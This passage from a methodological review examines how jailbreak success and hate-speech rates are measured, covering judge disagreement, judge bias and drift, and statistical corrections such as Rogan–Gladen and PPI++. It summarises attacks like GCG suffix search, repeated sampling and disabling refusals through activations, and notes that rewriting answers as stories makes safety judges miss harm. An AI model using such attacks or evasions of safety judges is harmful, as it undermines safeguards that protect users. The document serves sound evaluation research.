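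Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31 per cent for a rival attack, GCG, which searches for text to add to a request. But GCG got one response per request, while the new attack drew 392 and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98 per cent of the time.

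Chouldechova and colleagues tested this explanation on two Llama 2 models by generating 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 per cent, except under the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from repeated attempts.

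They also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues, the best had a success rate of 88 per cent on this model, and most were below 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that repeating an unaltered request may work as well as many elaborate jailbreaks.

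The same problem affects toxicity scores. HELM's sampling settings could make some models return nearly identical text five times, as Pozzobon and colleagues point out, so the five outputs would provide little more information than one.

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measurements can fail in several ways.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
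| The requests aren't harmful | One request in Chu and colleagues' "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten "political activities" requests, only one would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. |
| The judge makes different errors on different models | Two models comply with half of all requests. A judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both could report 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. |
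| The choice of judge reverses the ranking | With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent. |

The researchers also warn against comparing success rates across kinds of harm, because one set of requests may be much harder to refuse than another. A higher rate for hate than for violence might show only that the test's requests about hate were more cunningly written. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real users, because it then shows which kind of harm occurs more often in practice.

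Using the same detector throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Perspective, for example, gives inflated scores to German text. Chouldechova and colleagues add that different procedures can sometimes be the right choice. A researcher comparing toxic speech in English and French needs the same definition for both languages, but probably a different instrument for each.

This position paper's experiments use models from 2023 and do not study hate speech. But its main argument is about how to interpret the numbers, so it applies equally to newer models and to other harms. The paper describes undefined success criteria as a particular problem for contested concepts, and it gives hate speech as an example.

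### What 76 red-teaming papers count as success

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In June 2025, Wan and colleagues searched the main venues for research on language, human-computer interaction and AI, and found 433 papers on red teaming. They kept 76 that tested text-based language models or agents, and recorded how each paper defined harm.

| Source of the harmfulness criterion | Papers |
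|---|---|
| Definition from earlier work | 23 |
| No definition given | 23 |
| Left to an existing model that judged the outputs | 18 |
| Harm ratings | 12 |
| The authors' own definition | 5 |
| Safety classifier | 5 |
| Human annotators | 3 |

Some papers combined several sources, so the numbers add up to more than 76. Only five papers developed their own definition. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but readers have to guess what the success rates measure in the 23 papers without a definition. The sample includes only work whose authors call it red teaming, so these shares may not hold for jailbreak research in general.

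Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using GCG and a second attack that disables the model's refusals by altering its internal activations. They judged the same 2,080 responses with each of eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, according to five of these evaluators and to the human labels, which cover only the GCG responses.

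| Evaluator | GCG, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 3 | Refusals disabled, Llama 2 | Refusals disabled, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4 | 4.6 | 86.5 | 91.3 |

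Under GCG, the human labels show little difference between the two models. A paper that used the HarmBench classifier could report that Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while one that used OpenAI's moderation model could report the opposite. The HarmBench gap may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

OpenAI's moderation model also shows that a classifier can produce a plausible total while misjudging individual responses. It flagged 58 of the 1,040 GCG responses (5.6 per cent), close to the 48 that humans counted as successes (4.6 per cent). But 45 of its flags were false alarms, and it missed 35 of the successes.

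Many of the classifier's misses follow from its definition of harm, which has no category for misinformation. Of the 35 responses it missed, 23 answered requests for misinformation. Most of its false alarms on Llama 3 were plain errors. It flagged 34 responses that human labellers didn't count as harmful, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Those 32 were roughly 7 per cent of Llama 3's refusals, so OpenAI's warning about refusals matters in practice.

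The success rate also depended on the threshold. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3 per cent if only scores of 5 did.

The human labels are an imperfect standard because one person assigned them using one definition, and another annotator might have judged some responses differently. A response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave any steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work, but fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded their victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's model flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a parody.

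### What a crude but fixed measure can show

An inaccurate detector can still show a large change in one model if the detector's errors stay about the same. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high can still show that someone has lost ten.

Wan and colleagues' results support this narrower use. Disabling refusals worked far better than GCG on both models according to all eight evaluators. Even with OpenAI's moderation model, which agreed least with the human labels, the figure for Llama 2 rose from 3.5 per cent under GCG to 66.2 per cent with refusals disabled. The size of the difference varied by evaluator, from 58 to 91 percentage points, but a researcher who only wanted to know which attack was stronger could have used any of the eight.

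*Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of how to trigger toxic replies from chatbots, compared Perspective's classifications with the researchers' own and with those of other classifiers. It concluded that Perspective was imperfect but accurate enough for the study's evaluation. This suitably limited claim fits Wallach and colleagues' view that a measure can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

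Comparing a model's hate-speech scores before and after a change requires the same detector version, prompts and sampling settings both times. The change must also not affect the detector's errors, which is harder to ensure. Training the model on the detector's scores would affect them, and so would a jailbreak that tells the model to swear, since Perspective flags so much harmless swearing.

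## Do language-model judges measure hate speech better?

Researchers can grade replies with a large language model instead of a comment classifier. The language model can follow a written definition of hate speech and read the request along with the reply. On HateBench's outputs, one such judge was about as accurate as the best dedicated detector and handled GPT-4's friendly swearing much better than Perspective did. But it still flagged too much text as hateful, and judges' verdicts depend on the target group, the wording of the instructions and the version of the model.

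### How judges and guard models work

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a researcher instructs to label text. The instructions usually give a definition and the permitted labels, sometimes with examples. Researchers can change the definition to suit their study, which they could never do with Perspective. They can also give the judge the request along with the reply, which can show who "them" refers to in the reply.

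A guard model is a language model, usually fairly small, trained to label conversations with chatbots. Examples include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. WildGuard labels the request and the reply separately and also marks whether the reply is a refusal, so researchers don't need to find refusals by searching for apologies. Guard models cover many kinds of harm, so a researcher who counts every "unsafe" verdict is measuring more than hate speech.

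### Graders that check for compliance

Some graders used in jailbreak studies check whether the model did what the attacker asked. Wan and colleagues describe the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as checking for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. The grader in StrongREJECT, another benchmark, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Either grader can count polite instructions for a crime as a successful attack, but neither can count a rude refusal as one.

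Llama Guard 3 assesses whether the text itself is unsafe. On the 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, it found 45 of the 48 successful attacks and raised 20 false alarms. The HarmBench classifier found 27 and raised six false alarms. GPT-4o, given written criteria, agreed most closely with the human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and OpenAI's moderation model agreed least (0.21).

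All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes, so the evaluators disagreed about most of the responses that count toward the success rate.

Measuring compliance is a poor substitute for measuring hate speech when a jailbreak changes the tone of every answer. In the HateBench replication, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered many neutral or positive requests with hateful text. A compliance grader could count a hateful reply to a request for praise as a failed jailbreak, because the model didn't do what it was asked. It could also count a string of swearwords as a success if the request was for "something toxic", even if the text attacked nobody.

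### GPT-5-mini compared with human labels

Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the 7,838 human-labelled HateBench outputs before using it to label their own set. It matched the human label for 86.4 per cent of them. The table compares it with three detectors from the original study. F1 is for the hateful class only.

| Grader | F1 | Recall | Precision | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
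|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.865 | 0.918 | 0.817 | 299 | 748 |
| OpenAI moderation (older model) | 0.849 | 0.896 | 0.807 | about 380 | about 780 |
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.892 | about 700 | about 360 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.774 | about 480 | about 920 |

The 299 misses are 270 texts that GPT-5-mini called harmless and 29 that it labeled neither hateful nor harmless. Becker and colleagues compare GPT-5-mini's F1 of 0.865 with TweetHate's 0.864, but only the TweetHate figure is macro-averaged. When both are macro-averaged, the scores are about 0.867 and 0.864, so the two models are about equal on macro-averaged F1 as well as on accuracy.

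GPT-5-mini flagged nearly three harmless texts as hateful for every hateful text it missed. Overall, it flagged 12 per cent more texts than the human labellers did, almost the same excess as Perspective with its tuned threshold. Its errors were similar on the 900 new outputs that a person checked, where it flagged 58 harmless texts, missed 19 hateful ones and had an F1 of 0.846.

The instructions gave the United Nations' definition of hate speech, warned that profanity isn't necessarily hate and included a friendly text full of swearwords as an example of harmless output. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on 83 per cent of GPT-4's outputs, compared with about 62 per cent for Perspective, and the instructions probably helped. But they may also have caused some of the false alarms, because two of the four examples of hate were insults that mentioned no group. The instructions also left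 out the request that led to each output, so the test doesn't show how much a judge gains from seeing it.

The judge disagreed with the human labels most often on text from OPT (28.9 per cent) and least often on text from GPT-3.5 (6.2 per cent). OPT's rambling outputs were hard for the human labellers too. But the labellers agreed almost perfectly about GPT-4's text, so ambiguity can't explain the judge's 17 per cent error rate on that text.

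Accuracy also depended on which group the text was about. F1 was 0.754 for texts about Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people, but 0.915 for men, 0.955 for Mormons and 0.959 for Christians. Differences in the share of hateful texts explain little of the gap. In the new set, the judge labelled 44 per cent of the texts about Asian people and 55 per cent of those about Christians as hateful. With the judge's overall recall and specificity, that difference would change F1 by only about 0.03.

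Becker and colleagues don't report whether the errors for each group were mostly misses or false alarms. If they were mostly false alarms, as they were overall, a study using this judge would exaggerate how often a model attacks Asian people compared with Christians.

### A judge and a detector from the same company

In the replication, OpenAI's omni-moderation had a clear lead on the new outputs, which GPT-5-mini had labelled, but not on the original outputs, which humans had labelled.

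The lead may be an artefact of the labels, because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini, the judge that assigned them. Suppose the judge labels 100 harmless texts as hateful. A detector that makes the same mistake is scored as having 100 correct flags, while one that correctly passes the texts is scored as having 100 misses. Similar training data or definitions of hate could cause such shared mistakes.

The scores fit this explanation, since omni-moderation was the only detector whose precision and recall both rose between the two sets. Every other detector gained precision and lost recall. But the outputs had changed as well as the labels, so omni-moderation may really have been better on the new ones. Comparing the detectors on the 900 outputs with human labels, or using a judge from another company, would help settle the question.

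### How much do judges disagree?

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same artificial sentences about 125 groups. On 958,500 hateful sentences, the systems' average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The four general-purpose models ranged from 0.569 (GPT-4o) to 0.797 (Mistral Large).

These averages partly reflect different scales, since a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems. The scores for praise that contained a slur are better evidence of real disagreement. When the slurs were racial, especially against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation model between 0.018 and 0.142. OpenAI's model appeared to flag only texts that scored above 0.40, so it would have passed all of these.

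Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each model would apply the term without one. A safety study that supplied a written definition might get more agreement. It would still need a way to handle missing scores, because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs.

In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol separated how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater calls things hateful. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments. The researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing:

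log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, where higher answers are more hateful. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k. The rater's severity is α, and a rater with a higher severity is less likely to give a hateful rating. If one judge's severity is one unit higher than another's, its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers are lower by a factor of about 2.7, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 27 per cent.

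The language models ranked the comments much as people did (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.916). But they differed from people in severity and had a higher threshold for reporting dehumanisation or calls for violence. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. The measured rate of hate speech might therefore fall when a laboratory switches to a more capable judge, even if the tested model hasn't changed. People wrote the comments, so the size of this effect on chatbot text is unknown.

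### The same sentence about different groups

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether judges apply the same standard to every group. They filled 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful, with the names of seven groups in turn. Four current models labelled the resulting sentences in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set, which would normally be enough to call them reliable.

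Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2 per cent. Its average miss rate for the other six groups was about 1 per cent, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. The other two models showed little or no gap, so the problem depends on which model is the judge.

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. In 22 of its 30 misses, Hy4 described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the label, but this pattern is consistent with the errors.

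Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. A written definition therefore shows readers what a study meant to measure but doesn't guarantee that the judge measured it.

Taking a majority vote among several judges would help only if they made different mistakes. In this study, all four models were wrong about the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse of individuals, which the models labeled as hate speech and HateCheck did not.

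### Implicit hate and reclaimed slurs

The SoftHateBench results suggest that general-purpose judges recognise more implicit hate than most older detectors, but the judges still miss a lot. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that ordinary prompting found 42 to 59 per cent of implicitly hateful texts. A system of several cooperating language-model agents found 75 per cent, but it needs more than one model call per text. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported that older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too sensitive and flagged harmless text as hateful.

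Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for both judges and guard models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.30. Performance was worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Results also depended on the guard model, with ShieldGemma having the highest F1 and WildGuard the lowest.

### Sensitivity to style and instructions

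A judge should give the same verdict if only the style of an answer changes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers in several styles. When the answers became stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones, ShieldGemma 20 and WildGuard 12. Llama Guard instead wrongly flagged 6 points more of the harmless answers. The test covered harmful text in general, but the result matters for hate-speech studies whose jailbreaks ask for fiction or role-play.

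Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that most of eight safety judges barely reacted to changes in tone. For one judge that was vulnerable to them, new instructions to ignore tone reduced the errors about tenfold. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to change, but it also means that two studies can use the same model as a judge with different instructions and get different results.

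Giving the judge a role can also change its labels. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned political personas to language models. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, became more sensitive to hate against their assigned side than to hate against the other. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that including personality types in the instructions also changed hate-speech labels. Telling a judge to act as a particular kind of moderator changes the measurement, so researchers who do this should publish the full instructions.

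### Do judges stay the same over time?

A judge that runs on a company's servers can change over time, as Perspective did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing one version of a judge with another changed the verdicts, and that the size and direction of the change depended on the kind of text. It also warns that a provider's dated version may still change.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August 2026 under the same version name, while a related component stayed the same. It recommends recording the date of each measurement. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), by contrast, twelve judges rescored the same 12 essays at three points during data collection and showed no unannounced changes, though this check couldn't detect changes after the collection ended.

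None of these three studies is about hate speech, so they show that drift is possible but not how large it would be for a hate-speech judge. Researchers can avoid drift by saving an open model with its instructions and settings, or detect it by rescoring control texts.

### Comparing the instruments

| | Comment classifier | Guard model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HateBench's human-labelled outputs | 87% for TweetHate, 82% for Perspective | Not tested | 86 to 87% for GPT-5-mini |
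| Polite hostile arguments flagged in SoftHateBench | HateRoBERTa 12%, HateBERT 38% | Llama Guard 3 (1B) 17%, ShieldGemma 61% | DeepSeek-V3.1 36%, GPT-5-mini 70% |
| Context | Usually the text alone | Can include the request and the reply | Whatever the researcher includes |
| Cost | Perspective is free until it closes; small open models run on modest hardware | No fee per text for open models, but they need more computing power | A fee per text for commercial models; computing power for open ones |
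| Reproducibility | Good for stored models, poor for Perspective | Good if researchers store the model and instructions | The same for open models; commercial ones may change or disappear |
| Known biases | Swearing, identity words, dialect | Style of the answer, reclaimed slurs | Too many flags in the GPT-5-mini test; target group, instructions and persona |

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it once was. Becker and colleagues budgeted 15 dollars for OpenAI's models to cover the judging and some of the text generation. That is far cheaper than human labelling, although longer instructions or a larger judge would cost more.

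Judges often return a label instead of a score. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) could therefore report only precision and recall for GPT-5.1, but assessed Perspective and other classifiers across all thresholds. With a label, researchers don't have to choose a threshold, but they also can't trade misses against false alarms without rewriting the judge's instructions.

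Judges solve some of the earlier problems. Researchers can instruct them to ignore swearing, consider the request and treat refusals separately, and the better judges detect more of the hostility that is politely worded. For a study of jailbreaks that make a model swear, a judge with a clear definition of hate speech is a better choice than Perspective. The case for replacing TweetHate with a judge is weaker, because GPT-5-mini was no more accurate overall and raised twice as many false alarms.

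Language-model judges still treat groups unevenly and change between versions, and their instructions add a new source of error. Researchers can inspect and correct these instructions, which is an advantage over classifiers, but they need human labels for a sample of the outputs they are studying to know whether a correction has worked.

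## How far does classifier error distort a result, and can it be corrected?

When hateful outputs are rare, a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct flags. At the error rates HateBench reports for Perspective, a model that writes hate speech in 2 per cent of its outputs would appear to do so in 23 per cent. Researchers can correct such a rate, but a reliable correction needs human labels for a random sample of the same outputs, and the corrected rate often depends more on those labels than on the detector.

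### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Let p be the true share of hateful outputs, Se the detector's recall (its sensitivity) and Sp its specificity. The detector flags a share Se of the hateful outputs, which adds p·Se to the flagged rate. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, which adds (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The flagged rate q is the sum:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

On HateBench's outputs, Perspective had a recall of 0.867 and a specificity of about 0.78. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 outputs are hateful, Perspective flags about 17 of them and 216 of the other 980. About 7 per cent of those 233 flags are correct.

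| True rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 2% | 23% | 7% |
| 10% | 28% | 30% |
| 25% | 38% | 57% |
| 50% | 54% | 80% |
| 80% | 74% | 94% |

The flagged rate is too high when hate is rare and too low when it is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate of hate is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For Perspective this is 62 per cent. Excluding refusals, 61 per cent of HateBench's jailbroken outputs were hateful, so Perspective's total for them would be almost exactly right. A researcher who had checked Perspective only on those outputs might trust it, then overstate the rate more than tenfold on a safer model.

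Detector errors also make improvements look smaller. If safety training cut the true rate from 10 to 2 per cent, the flagged rate would fall only from 28 to 23 per cent. A developer who had prevented four-fifths of the hate speech would therefore report a drop of less than a fifth. In general, the difference between two flagged rates equals the difference between the true rates multiplied by J = Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J), which is about 0.65 here.

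These figures probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use. Answers about recipes or spreadsheets should trigger far fewer false alarms than HateBench's harmless outputs, which contain group names and swearwords. If specificity were 0.99 (an invented figure) and the true rate were 2 per cent, the classifier would flag 2.7 per cent of answers, and 64 per cent of those flags would be right.

Everyday text can be hard to classify. *HateDay* (2024), which studied a representative day on Twitter, found very little hate speech and much more text that was merely offensive. Classifiers lost precision because they gave many of the offensive posts high hate scores.

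### How unequal errors create false rankings

In HateBench, Perspective's specificity was 0.815 on GPT-3.5's outputs and 0.463 on GPT-4's. Differences like this can make a detector rank models incorrectly. If its error rates were the same on every model, its flagged rates would still be wrong, but the ranking would be correct.

Suppose both models wrote hate speech in 10 per cent of their outputs and Perspective flagged 87 per cent of it. With false-positive rates of 18.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.7 per cent for GPT-4, Perspective would flag 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's outputs (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.185) and 57 per cent of GPT-4's (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.537). GPT-4 would appear to write hate speech more than twice as often as GPT-3.5, even though the true rates were equal.

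Even if GPT-4 wrote no hate speech, the classifier would flag 54 per cent of its outputs. With the same assumed recall, GPT-3.5 would have to write hate speech in about half of its outputs to be flagged as often.

Classifier error also distorts results on HateBench's real outputs. Human labellers found hate in 72 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers and 31 per cent of GPT-4's. Judging by its error rates on each model, Perspective flagged about 73 and 67 per cent, which shrinks the gap from 41 percentage points to about 6.

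Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula for attack success rates and collect evidence that judges' errors vary in this way. According to one study they cite, two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add nonsense strings to the request, which may cause the model to write confused text that judges wrongly count as a success.

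### Working backwards from the flagged rate

If recall and specificity are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. With a flagged rate of 0.233, a recall of 0.867 and a specificity of 0.78, it gives 0.013 / 0.647, or 2 per cent, which is correct.

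But a small change in specificity changes the estimate a lot.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | −1.1% |
| 0.78 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 4.9% |
| 0.82 | 7.7% |

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed specificity because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The formula subtracts the expected false alarms (22 points) from the flagged rate (23.3 points) and bases the estimate on the small difference. Raising the assumed specificity by two points more than doubles the estimate, and lowering it by two points makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate.

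Few studies measure a detector's specificity to within two points. Even HateBench's 4,197 harmless texts leave a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. With this uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0 to 4 per cent. Using HateBench's specificity for a different model is much riskier, given how much GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed.

Lee and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty. Let n be the number of outputs the detector scored, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of harmless and hateful texts that people labelled to estimate its error rates. The variance of the estimate is approximately

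[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

A 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. When hate is rare, the second term dominates, so the width of the interval depends mainly on how many harmless texts people have labelled. A poor detector has a small J, and dividing by J² widens the interval further.

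If 2 per cent of outputs are hateful and Perspective has the error rates measured on HateBench, people would have to label about 15,000 harmless texts to get the margin of error down to one percentage point. They could get the same margin without Perspective by labelling about 750 random outputs and reporting the hateful share.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, when recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. At 0.90 each, the correction is more precise only for true rates between 17 and 83 per cent. By the same calculation, Perspective's error rates on HateBench are too high for the correction to be more precise at any true rate, while TweetHate's make it more precise between roughly 22 and 62 per cent. A safety-trained model's true rate will usually be below that range.

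### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to find the detector's error rates. If the labelled texts are a random sample of the outputs under study, they also give a direct estimate of how common hate speech is. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It starts with the detector's flagged rate for the unlabelled outputs, then adds the average difference between the human labels and the detector's labels in the sample.

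Suppose a model writes 10,500 outputs in response to independent prompts. People label a random sample of 500, and the detector flags 1,200 of the other 10,000, or 12 per cent. These are the invented results for the sample.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, according to people | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless, according to people | 38 | 437 | 475 |
| Total | 58 | 442 | 500 |

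People found hate in 5.0 per cent of the sample and the detector flagged 11.6 per cent, so the detector's rate was 6.6 points too high. Subtracting 6.6 from 12.0 gives an estimate of 5.4 per cent.

The interval calculation counts each false alarm as −1, each miss as +1 and each correct classification as 0. The variance of these 500 values is 43/500 − 0.066², or about 0.082. Dividing by 500 and adding the variance of the flagged rate (0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000) gives 0.00017. The square root is 0.013, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.013, or 2.6 percentage points.

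A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the detector's verdicts count. It can be written as

estimate = h + λ(q − qₛ)

h is the share of the sample that people labelled hateful, qₛ is the share of the sample that the detector flagged, and q is the share of the unlabelled outputs that it flagged. With λ = 1, the estimate is the ordinary prediction-powered one, and with λ = 0 it does not use the detector. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the shortest interval, which is about 0.32 in this example.

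| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate without correction | 12.0% | 11.4 to 12.6% |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 3.1 to 6.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.6% | 2.0 to 9.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.4% | 2.8 to 8.0% |
| PPI++ | 5.1% | 3.4 to 6.8% |

The uncorrected rate has the shortest interval only because the detector scored so many outputs. That interval describes how often the detector flags text, not how often the model writes hate speech, so scoring a million outputs would make it shorter and even more misleading.

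PPI++ does best, but its margin of error is only 0.2 points smaller in each direction than that of the human labels alone. In this example, adding 10,000 detector verdicts helps about as much as adding 150 human labels, a modest gain but still a useful one because the verdicts cost almost nothing. The benefit grows with the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels, which is only 0.49 here.

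PPI++ also works better with a poor detector. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead becomes highly unstable, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

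All these calculations apply to single outputs. They don't correct a metric that counts a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 outputs is flagged, because each extra output is another chance for a false alarm. To correct that metric, people would need to label all 25 outputs for a random sample of prompts.

### What happened when researchers tried these corrections

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen estimator on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers used the human votes on a random tenth of the pairs to estimate the judge's error rates, then tried to recover each chatbot's true win rate on the rest. They repeated this 100 times for each of six chatbots.

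The correction removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 per cent of the trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish between chatbots of similar quality. None of the seven judges tested on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone.

Fiedler's results are more worrying because the correction made a comparison worse. He had two language models judge answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

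| Method | Gemma's lead, first judge | Gemma's lead, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels without correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the raw results wrongly put Qwen ahead. Applying one set of error rates to both models enlarged the mistake, and the correct result fell well outside the intervals. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead.

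The same thing would happen with Perspective. In the example above, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a true rate of 10 per cent, but their flagged rates were 25 and 57 per cent respectively. Correcting both with Perspective's overall recall and specificity gives estimates of 5 and 54 per cent. This correction makes the comparison worse, widening the false gap from 32 to 49 points, because the formula divides the gap by J.

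Neither of these tests is about hate speech. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Noisy but Valid*, with experiments on Jigsaw's comments and on hate-speech data. They test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, which developers often need to know before release.

Their method converts the limit into a flagged rate. If the limit is 10 per cent and the classifier has the invented sample's recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.92, a model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 15.2 per cent. The method subtracts a margin for uncertainty, here 2.3 points, so that such a model has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing. The model in the sample passes because its flagged rate of 12.0 per cent is below the resulting threshold of 12.9 per cent, although it would have failed if that rate had been compared directly with the 10 per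 cent limit.

Feng and colleagues found that their test performs much better when the judge's error rates are known exactly than when researchers have to estimate them. They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference can be better at recognising a safe model, but they prefer their own method because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

Another approach is designed to make better use of a small number of labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the labelled sample makes plausible. This makes the estimates more stable but introduces some bias. The average squared error was up to 9 per cent lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30 per cent lower when they also let the error rates vary with the judge's confidence.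 The gains were largest when there were few labels, but they are too small to replace a decent sample.

### Why people must read unflagged outputs

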